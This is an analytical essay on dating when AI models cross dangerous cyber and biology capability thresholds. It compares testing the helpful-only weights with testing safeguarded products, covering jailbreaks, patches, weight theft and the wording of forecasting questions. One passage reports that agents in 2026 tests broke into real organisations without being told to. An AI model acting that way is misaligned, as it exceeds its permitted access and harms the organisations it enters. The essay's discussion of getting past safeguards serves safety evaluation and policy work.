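After an attack becomes public, investigators still have to establish who carried it out and whether AI helped. In October 2026, hackers disabled refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards 29 days later, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. People had speculated that AI was involved, but the evidence France cited concerned the hackers' servers, methods and language. In the British pensions attack, by contrast, officials blamed AI within days of announcing the disruption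 but did not name the attackers or the tools. If that early judgement proves wrong, a misuse date based on it would be too early.

Stolen accounts make attribution harder. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports Amazon's finding that some ARTEX users stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for searching for more. The developer's records would then point to the victim of the theft.

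Reports can also differ on the extent of a known campaign. Both iAfrica and The Vanguard USA cite the security firm CrowdStrike on a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda. One says the group compromised at least nine of more than 200 targeted organisations, and the other says it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. They may be using different definitions or describing different stages of the investigation. A forecast that required 100 successful breaches could resolve either way, depending on which report was used.

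In biology, the rarity of attackers probably matters most. Suppose people make *λ* serious attempts a year once a capability exists, and each has a probability *q* of producing a documented case. If the attempts are independent and spread evenly, the average wait for the first documented case is 1/(*λq*) years. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*λqt*)

If there are two attempts a year and each has a 10% chance of producing a documented case, the average wait for a case is five years, and the chance of going 18 months without one is 74%. After 18 months without a case, someone who had put the probability that the capability exists at 50% should lower it only to about 43%.

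Eighteen months without a documented case would be much stronger evidence in cybersecurity that the capability doesn't exist. With 1,000 attempts a year and a 1% chance that each produces a documented case, the first should appear after about five weeks on average. These rates are invented, and the real rate of attempts in biology is especially uncertain. If there are fewer than two attempts a year in biology, 18 months without a documented case is even weaker evidence there.

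## Which version should date a crossing?

The right version depends on what the date is for. A security team needs to know when a model's weights became worth stealing, while an official deciding whether the public may use a product needs to know what the public can do with it. Most people who have taken a position write about which version to test rather than about dates. But the choice of test limits which crossing can be dated, because testing one version can't show when the other crossed.

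### Dating by the helpful-only version

OpenAI comes closest to holding this view. In its Preparedness Framework, it commits to measuring dangerous capabilities on a version with a "negligible rate" of safety refusals, using the most capable settings and the best available tools, to approximate everything a determined attacker could extract. The rating doesn't depend on how many people can use the model. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and still rated it Critical.

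For any one set of weights, the helpful-only version crosses a capability threshold no later than the safeguarded system does, because safeguards can only restrict what the weights can already do. If a product seems to cross first because it has better tools than the testers used, the helpful-only test was too weak.

The helpful-only date also stays the same when a developer changes a classifier, and it covers every way around the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues list jailbreaks, theft, insiders and fine-tuning services that let customers remove a hosted model's refusals. Testing only the standard product would miss that last route.

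Another argument is that different developers' models can take the same capability test, however different their products are. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cyber that starts with The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model would reach the lowest level once it completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using fixed testing software and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. Higher levels would cover finding flaws without human help and breaking into hardened targets.

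On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested a more general way to set shared thresholds, using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) alongside other tests. External filters wouldn't affect perplexity. But TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Results from testing the weights can be compared only if developers also agree on the test.

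One objection to a helpful-only date is that it can record a hazard nobody outside the company can reach. If a model stays in a secure building and nobody misuses it there, the public is no worse off. Defenders of the early date can reply that someone may steal the weights, and that agents in the 2026 tests broke into real organisations without being told to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and the early Astra results as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

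This reply is stronger for hacking than for biology. An agent with a network connection can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but making a biological weapon normally requires a laboratory and a person who intends to make one. An unreleased model with dangerous biology skills is therefore a hazard mainly because someone could steal it or an insider could misuse it.

Another objection is that the helpful-only date gives no credit for safeguards. Two developers with equally capable models get the same date, even if one has excellent safeguards and the other has none. OpenAI addresses this by judging capabilities and safeguards separately. It puts the test results in a Capabilities Report and the case for its safeguards in a Safeguards Report, so a developer can get credit for safeguards without changing the capability finding. This works only if people hear about both judgements, and news coverage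 of a Critical rating may leave out the safeguards.

Early dates can also become less persuasive. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. If several models cross a biological threshold and years pass without an attack, officials may stop acting on the next announcement, even though the absence of attacks is weak evidence about whether the capability exists.

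### Dating by the safeguarded system

The argument for using the safeguarded version is that harm depends on what attackers can obtain. Clymer and colleagues base their safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) on this idea. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also concerns added harm, and xAI judged Grok 4.20 "with safeguards".

A date based on harm can also depend on defenses outside the product. Clymer and colleagues note that society can reduce the damage from a successful attack or make success less likely, for example by using AI to fix flaws in critical infrastructure quickly. If defenders fixed enough of these flaws, a system could fall back below a harm threshold even though its weights, filters, and capability test scores had not changed.

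*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that a developer can withdraw a model it serves over an interface if people clearly misuse it, and that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June, so fast withdrawal is practical. But the developer has to notice the misuse first, and by then an attacker who needs only one success may have finished. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them.

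The main weakness of this approach is that safeguard tests give only a lower bound on what attackers will get, as Bowen and colleagues point out. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that Astra did not refuse was almost five times smaller, a large improvement, but the tests cover only the jailbreaks in OpenAI's collection.

Capability tests also give a lower bound, as OpenAI says of its own. The problem is worse for safeguards because many more people start looking for weaknesses after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing throughout deployment. Its red team would search for months at a time, follow social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer would act when it predicted that risk would exceed the limit. A predicted crossing is more useful than an observed one for preventing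 harm, but harder to check afterwards, because the developer's response may have prevented the crossing.

Outsiders also have trouble verifying the status of a safeguarded system. They can repeat a capability test if they have access to the helpful-only version and the right tools, but checking a claim about safeguards requires continuing data that only the developer has. Anterola and colleagues say outsiders could already verify part of their cyber minimum through standard tests, but no existing body can force companies to open the rest to an audit.

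Even with the data, an auditor needs a standard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying what level of assurance OpenAI requires. Unless a developer specifies how reliable its safeguards must be, an outsider can't determine the day they stopped being reliable enough.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, using a secure on-site environment. This could largely answer the objection for OpenAI, but a pilot at one company doesn't allow comparisons of dates across the industry. Bowen and colleagues propose making access a legal duty. Developers would give government testers confidential results for both versions, and the testers would publish summaries. Article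 92 of the EU's AI Act already allows authorities to evaluate general-purpose models, with access to source code if necessary.

### When a patch undoes a crossing

Once a set of weights can do something, it stays able to do it. Later tests may show that the ability appeared earlier than people thought, or that the original test was too easy, but these findings only correct the record. A safeguarded system, by contrast, can actually cross a threshold and later fall back below it.

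Suppose a model's weights cross a threshold on 1 March, and the developer releases the model behind safeguards on 1 May. Somebody reports a universal jailbreak on 10 June, and the developer patches it on 17 June. A second appears on 5 August, and the developer patches it on 9 August. On 1 September, with the system below the threshold again, one person could date the crossing to 10 June, and another could say that the current system has never crossed.

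A list of periods would describe this history better than a single date. The known periods of exposure add up to 11 days. If both jailbreaks had worked since the release and somebody had kept them private, the system would have been exposed for all 100 days from 1 May to 9 August. The public record can't establish where the actual total falls between 11 and 100 days.

A patch also doesn't take back what attackers already have, so someone who got hazardous instructions on 12 June still has them in September. The first jailbreak permanently establishes that someone outside the company has been able to get the capability, but what a new customer can get may change with every patch. An old jailbreak can also start working again after an update, which is one reason to retest each new system against the jailbreaks found earlier, as OpenAI does.

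### Reading the two results together

Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer needs both results to decide what to do next, because each of their four combinations of capability and refusal calls for a different step.

| Are the weights dangerous? | Does the product refuse reliably? | What the developer could release | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably a hosted model or open weights | Allow for abilities that the tests missed |
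| No | No | Possibly this model | Improve safeguards before building a stronger one |
| Yes | Yes | Possibly a hosted model with restrictions, but not the weights | Guard against theft, and make safeguards highly reliable before offering fine-tuning |
| Yes | No | Nothing yet | Strengthen the safeguards |

A developer's new models move between rows as they become more capable. The helpful-only date is the day the weights first become dangerous, and the safeguarded date is the day a released model reaches the bottom row. The two dates coincide if the company's refusals are already poor when it releases its first dangerous model. If the refusals hold, the safeguarded date may be much later or may never come.

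Refusal tests on a harmless model therefore help forecast whether the public will be able to use the next model's dangerous abilities. Bowen and colleagues recommend these tests for all models, along with a separate test of how easily someone can get around the safeguards. An early draft of the EU's AI code of practice likewise asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards.

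Anterola and colleagues go further and treat release conditions as part of the hazard itself, calling them "constitutive rather than incidental". They scale harm by an exposure factor because, on this view, a model's hazard cannot be assessed without specifying who can use it.

Their proposed alarm, however, doesn't depend on who has access to the model. They would require stronger safeguards at the first complete network attack, whether the model was secret or public, and they say this level would be justified even if their harm estimates changed. This is compatible with treating access as part of the hazard, because the alarm doesn't decide whether a company may release the model. But it means that even people who hold that view would start their inquiry with a date based on the weights.

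Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test a model both with and without safeguards. They describe an opposing view that a safety case needs only one convincing argument. On that view, a developer can stop testing once it shows either that the model lacks the dangerous ability even without safeguards or that the safeguards reliably block access to it. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers plan. A company that stops after the first argument won't know whether its refusals will protect its next model. If it relies only on the second, it won't know how much harm a safeguard failure could do.

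The one-argument view seems right for approving a single release if the argument is convincing, but it works less well for dating a crossing. Showing that the weights lack an ability means that neither date has arrived, whereas showing that the safeguards hold leaves the helpful-only date unknown, and that date could have passed months earlier. Clymer and colleagues also treat a safety case as an ongoing process, so a developer has to keep checking that its argument still holds.

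### What the date is for

| Purpose | Version to test | Date or dates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Helpful-only | A warning before the crossing |
| Preparing defences | Helpful-only, then whatever attackers are likely to get first | When the ability exists, and when attackers are likely to have it |
| Approving release | Helpful-only, and the exact product | When the weights crossed, and when the safeguards became sufficient |
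| Recording harm | Whichever version the attacker used | When the misuse happened |

A thief can copy an unfinished model, so developers have to secure it before release. OpenAI requires security controls during development for any model that reaches its High capability threshold. For AI self-improvement, which it also tracks, these controls are the only protection it specifies at that level. Results from a safeguarded product would be irrelevant to the decision to apply them.

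A company that waits for a confirmed crossing could still act too late. OpenAI says it will start preparing safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it tightened security for Astra 25 days before declaring the model Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would go further and require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal use and external release, with different protections at each stage. A company can therefore need an earlier warning for staff use of a model than for customer use.

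OpenAI's rules lagged behind its models. In April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the level at which the framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate protections. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition.

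People preparing defences need two dates to know how long they have. Suppose they need six months to fix the most important systems, and open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for hacking in July 2026. Defenders who start on the day the ability first appears might finish in time. If they wait two months for a safeguarded product to go on sale, they will have only two to five months left and will finish late. OpenAI also wants advanced models to help defenders find flaws before attackers do, which requires acting on the earlier date.

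The date when attackers gain a dangerous capability may depend on more than one company. Even if one company's safeguards are perfect, a competitor could release an equally capable model with none. A defender who watched only the first company's safeguarded system could therefore miss that date.

To approve a release, a developer or regulator needs to know both what the weights can do and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI published both judgements about Astra on 1 September, declaring that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The judgement about safeguards applies only to the product that OpenAI assessed. Under its framework, OpenAI has to reassess a model if it offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights. The date the weights crossed the threshold would stay the same, but the earlier approval would not cover the new release.

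No test can establish in advance when actual harm will occur. Investigators need to record when the misuse happened, which version the attacker used, what safeguards it had, and how the attacker got access. Misuse through an ordinary account could mean that a classifier failed or that the developer allowed the request. If the attacker stole a vetted user's account, the access controls failed. Without these details, the developer may not know what to fix.

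### What a developer gains from a later date

Dating a crossing later postpones expensive work. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost". Anterola and colleagues worry that a company with weak or uncheckable thresholds can release models sooner while claiming commitments similar to its competitors', and that those competitors then feel pressure to follow. They note that California's SB-53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a common minimum. A company can therefore act late and still comply with its framework if the trigger written into it is late.

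If only the safeguarded date counts, a developer can postpone that date by building better safeguards, which is a good incentive, but also by searching less hard for jailbreaks. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 expert hours to find on average. Ten people working 40-hour weeks would find it in about two and a half weeks, and one person would need about 25. The safeguards are equally weak in both cases, but the crossing would be dated about five months later if only one person searched.

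Developers can manipulate a helpful-only date too, by using poor tools or running few tests. In Anterola and colleagues' proposal, a model reaches the lowest level with one completed attack, because that raises the statistical lower bound on its completion rate above zero. A model that finishes one run in 20 has a 40% chance of reaching that level in 10 runs and a 79% chance in 30, so a company that wanted a later date would choose 10. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of runs, the token budget and the software in advance, so the company couldn't make that choice after seeing early results. Fixing the number of red-team hours would also help when testing safeguards, though an hour of one expert's work may be worth much more than an hour of another's.

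A company can also benefit from how it dates a competitor's crossing. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI therefore needs to know what the competitor's weights can do and how well the competitor's safeguards work. If it looked only at the weights, it could use a well-protected competitor as an excuse to lower its own safeguards.

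Companies have some incentives to report an early date. A high cyber rating may help sell a model to defenders, and Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. A company could advertise an early helpful-only crossing to show how capable its model is, then point to the safeguarded product when someone asks for stronger protection. This would be harder if the company had to publish both dates and accept the security requirements that came with the earlier one.

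## How should a forecasting question name the version?

Several forecasting projects have asked when AI will cross a dangerous capability threshold. Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers, and Manifold runs markets in play money. On both, someone eventually resolves each question by ruling on what happened, so that the forecasts can be scored. If the question doesn't say whether it means the helpful-only model or the safeguarded system, the ruling may depend on a choice between them that the forecasters didn't know they were betting on.

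### A survey that named the version

AI Digest named the version in its survey of forecasts for 2025. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Four questions used the scorecard from OpenAI's original framework, which graded risks from Low to Critical. For each, participants forecast whether OpenAI would report a model with a "pre-mitigation score" at or above a stated level by the end of 2025.

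| Category and level | Median forecast | Organisers' plan in May 2025 | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Medium | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy, Medium | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), High | 30% | Ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion, High | 40% | Ambiguous | None, category removed |

The two Medium questions would probably have resolved the same way for the safeguarded system, because OpenAI's old rules called for mitigations only at High or above. The choice of version could change the answer on CBRN.

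The questions named the version, but they also depended on OpenAI continuing to publish the same scores. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. It now prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and it no longer tracks persuasion. It also replaced the CBRN category with a narrower one for biology and chemistry, so Binksmith and colleagues planned to resolve the CBRN question as ambiguous.

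The organisers later changed their minds and resolved the question Yes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Eli Lifland made the resolution decisions, according to his note in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The decision is defensible, since OpenAI had been treating models as High in biology since July 2025. But a strict reader could have held to the old category and declared no result. Someone who required a confirmed finding could have resolved it No, because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution.

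The decision greatly affected the forecasters' scores. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% scores 0.49 if the answer is Yes and 0.09 if it is No.

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and says GPT-5.2 seems to have met the bar. That may be right, but the question's Yes resolution is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI still described its High label in biology as a precaution nine months later, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's summary also shortens the question to whether the risk level would rise from medium to high, so readers could easily take the Yes as a judgement about the product on sale.

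Metaculus carried the same four questions and resolved the ones on cybersecurity and autonomy Yes, but the persuasion question was still at 15% and showed no resolution. In July 2025, nine forecasters put the CBRN question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st …* (2024), at 40%. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after GPT-5's release in August, quotes 65% for the same wording. A year later Metaculus showed 10% and no resolution, although the survey's organisers had already resolved the question Yes. Forecasters may have decided that a score under the old framework would never appear, since the fall to 10% can't reflect any loss of ability in the models.

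### What counts as a report?

Metaculus also has a series of questions about dates under OpenAI's newer framework. The one on cybersecurity, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the …* (2025), had a forecast in October 2025 of 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. Only one person had made a forecast, so the dates don't show what forecasters in general believed, but they do show how much it matters whether a precautionary classification counts. OpenAI first treated a model as High, as a precaution, on 5 February 2026. If that counts, the forecast for High was 74 days too late. If only an unqualified finding counts, the latest possible date for High is 1 September, when OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and the forecast could be up to 134 days too early.

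The difference is larger in biology. The only forecaster on Metaculus expected High on 14 April 2026. OpenAI reached High in July 2025, the month the question opened, if precautionary ratings count, but had still not reached it in September 2026 if they don't. A resolver who relied on the press would probably have chosen July 2025, since Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes ChatGPT Agent as having rated High that month. The same article reported OpenAI's warning that future models would probably reach High in cyber, eight weeks before OpenAI rated any model High in cyber. A question should therefore also say that a warning about future models doesn't count.

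A question about Anthropic's safety levels had a similar problem. *AI and Biological Risk* quotes a 37% chance that Anthropic would "announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3" before the end of 2025. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, as a precaution. The forecasters may have missed the news, but it seems more likely that they doubted whether precautionary protections would count.

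| Question | If precautions count | If only confirmed findings count | If the safeguarded system has to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model at High on CBRN by the end of 2025 | Yes, using the new biology category | Probably no | Probably no |
| First OpenAI model at High in cyber | 5 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 at the latest | No date established |
| First OpenAI model at Critical in cyber | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | No date established |
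| Anthropic model at ASL-3 by the end of 2025 | Yes, in May 2025 | Unclear | Not established |

The series' question on AI self-improvement drew more interest, and 42 forecasters on Metaculus expected an OpenAI model to reach High in April 2029. OpenAI's definition of High partly settles which version counts, because it concerns how much the model helps OpenAI's own researchers. They can use internal versions, so strong filters on a public product would matter little. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes the definition in full and resolves "as reported by OpenAI".

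An older Manifold market, *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, has much clearer rules about the version. Unreleased models count, and so does a model that would be High without its mitigations, "even if all publicly available versions have mitigations in place". The market covers models from any developer and uses OpenAI's definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023, so the 2025 rewrite did not affect it.

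The market's weakness is that traders had to bet partly on the judgement of one person, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He answers questions about the rules and picks the winner once he is at least 90% confident. Traders pressed him on what the definitions meant, and one asked whether advice on making mustard gas would count as a CBRN threat. He replied, sensibly, that it presumably would not.

### A study that separated ability from safeguards

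The Forecasting Research Institute handled safeguards more carefully in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models reached a stated ability, and for scenarios with added safeguards.

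The institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' median answers.

| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against misuse | 0.4% |

On these figures, safeguards remove about 89% of the risk that the influenza scenario adds, (1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3), though this is approximate because it compares medians. The 0.4% also assumes both that developers keep frontier models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and that DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. It therefore can't show how much a developer's own safeguards would achieve. Even if a model were easy to jailbreak, the risk could stay low because suppliers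 refused the attacker's orders.

Even so, asking separately about ability and safeguards shows readers which belief produces the risk estimate. A single question about "the risk from AI" would have mixed the two beliefs.

Most participants expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, three months before the study came out. Asking about a helpful-only version would not have made the forecast more accurate. If the o3 that SecureBio tested refused any questions, the same model without refusals could have done at least as well, so the question would if anything have resolved earlier. Only a question about a product that blocks virology could have resolved much later.

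A virology test also measures something narrower than the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the result of the randomised laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which AI gave novices no clear benefit. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They estimated that this risk would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial showed a fivefold benefit. A question about such a repeat should state whether the participants get a safeguarded system or a helpful-only one.

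### How 80%, 56% and 17% can be the same opinion

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the helpful-only version of a model will cross a threshold by a given date. If it does, she puts the chance that the model will also be on general release by then at 70%. If both happen, she puts the chance that somebody will have confirmed a universal jailbreak in that field by the same date at 30%.

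| What has to happen by the date | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only version crosses | 0.80 | 80% |
| It crosses, and the model is on general release | 0.80 × 0.70 | 56% |
| Both, and a universal jailbreak is confirmed | 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 | 17% |

Now suppose a colleague holds the same beliefs, and someone asks both of them whether AI will "cross the threshold" by that date. One is thinking about the weights and says 80%, while the other is thinking about what the public can get and says 17%. They seem to disagree strongly, but new evidence about the model won't reconcile their answers, because they already agree about the model.

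Two people can also disagree about the weights but give the same forecast for general release. One may think the weights are 80% likely to cross the threshold and the other 60%, yet both forecast 56% because the second expects a faster launch. They would give different advice on when to secure the weights, but this would not be clear from their forecasts.

Vague wording can also hurt a good forecaster's score. Suppose a model's weights cross the threshold and the model goes on sale, but nobody confirms a jailbreak. A forecast of 80% then gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.04 if the resolver judges the weights, but 0.64 if the resolver requires a confirmed jailbreak.

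Asking all three questions together avoids most of this and also helps catch errors. Each later event requires the one before it, so anyone who gives the jailbreak question a higher probability than the helpful-only one has misread something. The 17% covers only jailbreaks, not theft of the weights or an equally capable model from another company.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence have the same problem on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues attribute much apparent disagreement to differing definitions and targets, such as whether people mean technical ability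 or deployment. They also found that substantial disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition. Naming the version should therefore remove disputes about thresholds that arise only because people mean different versions, but many other disputes should remain.

### A specimen question

By December 2026, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, its hardened simulated network, and two of them had taken it over. A forecaster could ask:

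*By 31 December 2027, will a model from a developer other than OpenAI take over Zero Energy (A) with its safeguards off, and (B) as the public can use it?*

| Field | Part A | Part B | Fallback source or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Helpful-only, or the least restricted version that testers receive | The standard product | The developer's system card |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off, trained refusals removed where possible | All on, and help from a fallback model counts | The testers' description of their set-up |
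| Who has access | Anyone, including only the developer's staff | Any paying customer, without individual vetting | The developer's help pages on the day of the test |
| Test and budget | One full success in up to 12 attempts, at $1,000 or less each | The same, after up to 100 expert hours of looking for jailbreaks | A network that AISI has publicly called at least as hard |
| Who confirms | AISI, in a published report | AISI, in a published report | CAISI, then a system card that names the version |
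| Precautionary declarations | Don't count | Don't count | The developer's written clarification, otherwise treat as a precaution |
| Jailbreak later patched | Doesn't apply | Counts if it worked on the product then on sale | The developer's notice of the fix |
| Date | Day of the successful run, if published by 30 June 2028 | The same | Publication date of the report |

Part B can't be Yes unless part A is also Yes. This holds even if the product succeeds only through its fallback model, because that model then has the ability itself.

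The question also needs a budget limit. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2025 survey, writes in Planned Obsolescence that a precise prediction must state how much computing the AI may use. She thinks the exact figure seldom matters, since AI usually either fails at any realistic price or succeeds cheaply, and she suggests using the cost of hiring a person as the default limit. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429, so a $1,000 limit leaves room for a less efficient model. A $200 limit could have excluded Astra on most attempts.

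Allowing six months for publication prevents a slow report, like the FBI's warning about ARTEX, from making a question resolve No when it should resolve Yes. A longer window would include more late reports but would make forecasters wait longer for their scores.

The specimen question also needs a rule for successes that occur before it opens, since another company's model may already have the ability. These successes should count, because the question is whether the ability exists by the deadline. Mowshowitz made the same choice when a trader asked what would happen if a model had met one of his thresholds before OpenAI published them.

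### If nobody publishes the result

AISI generally needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards off, and a developer may refuse or keep the result private. The specimen question still puts government testers first because, as Anterola and colleagues note, outsiders often can't check a company's internal tests.

If a question resolves No when nobody publishes a qualifying test, the forecast depends partly on whether someone will publish one. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the ability will exist and, if it does, a 60% chance that anybody will publish such a test. Their forecast for the question should then be 48%. A reader who took this as the chance that the ability will exist would badly underestimate it.

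A better rule would cancel each part of the question if nobody publishes a qualifying test for it, and resolve it No only if the tested models fail. This rule would still be biased if developers let testers publish failures but not successes. A companion question on whether AISI will publish any such test would at least show how much secrecy forecasters expect.

Questions that use a company's own capability levels should allow for the company changing them again. OpenAI was revising its framework again in August 2026, so a question about "High" or "Critical" should quote the definition in force when the question opens and name a judge to apply it if OpenAI stops using it. But a company that adopts new definitions may stop testing against the old ones. The judge would then have to rely on results that measure something slightly different, as the organisers of the 2025 survey did with CBRN.
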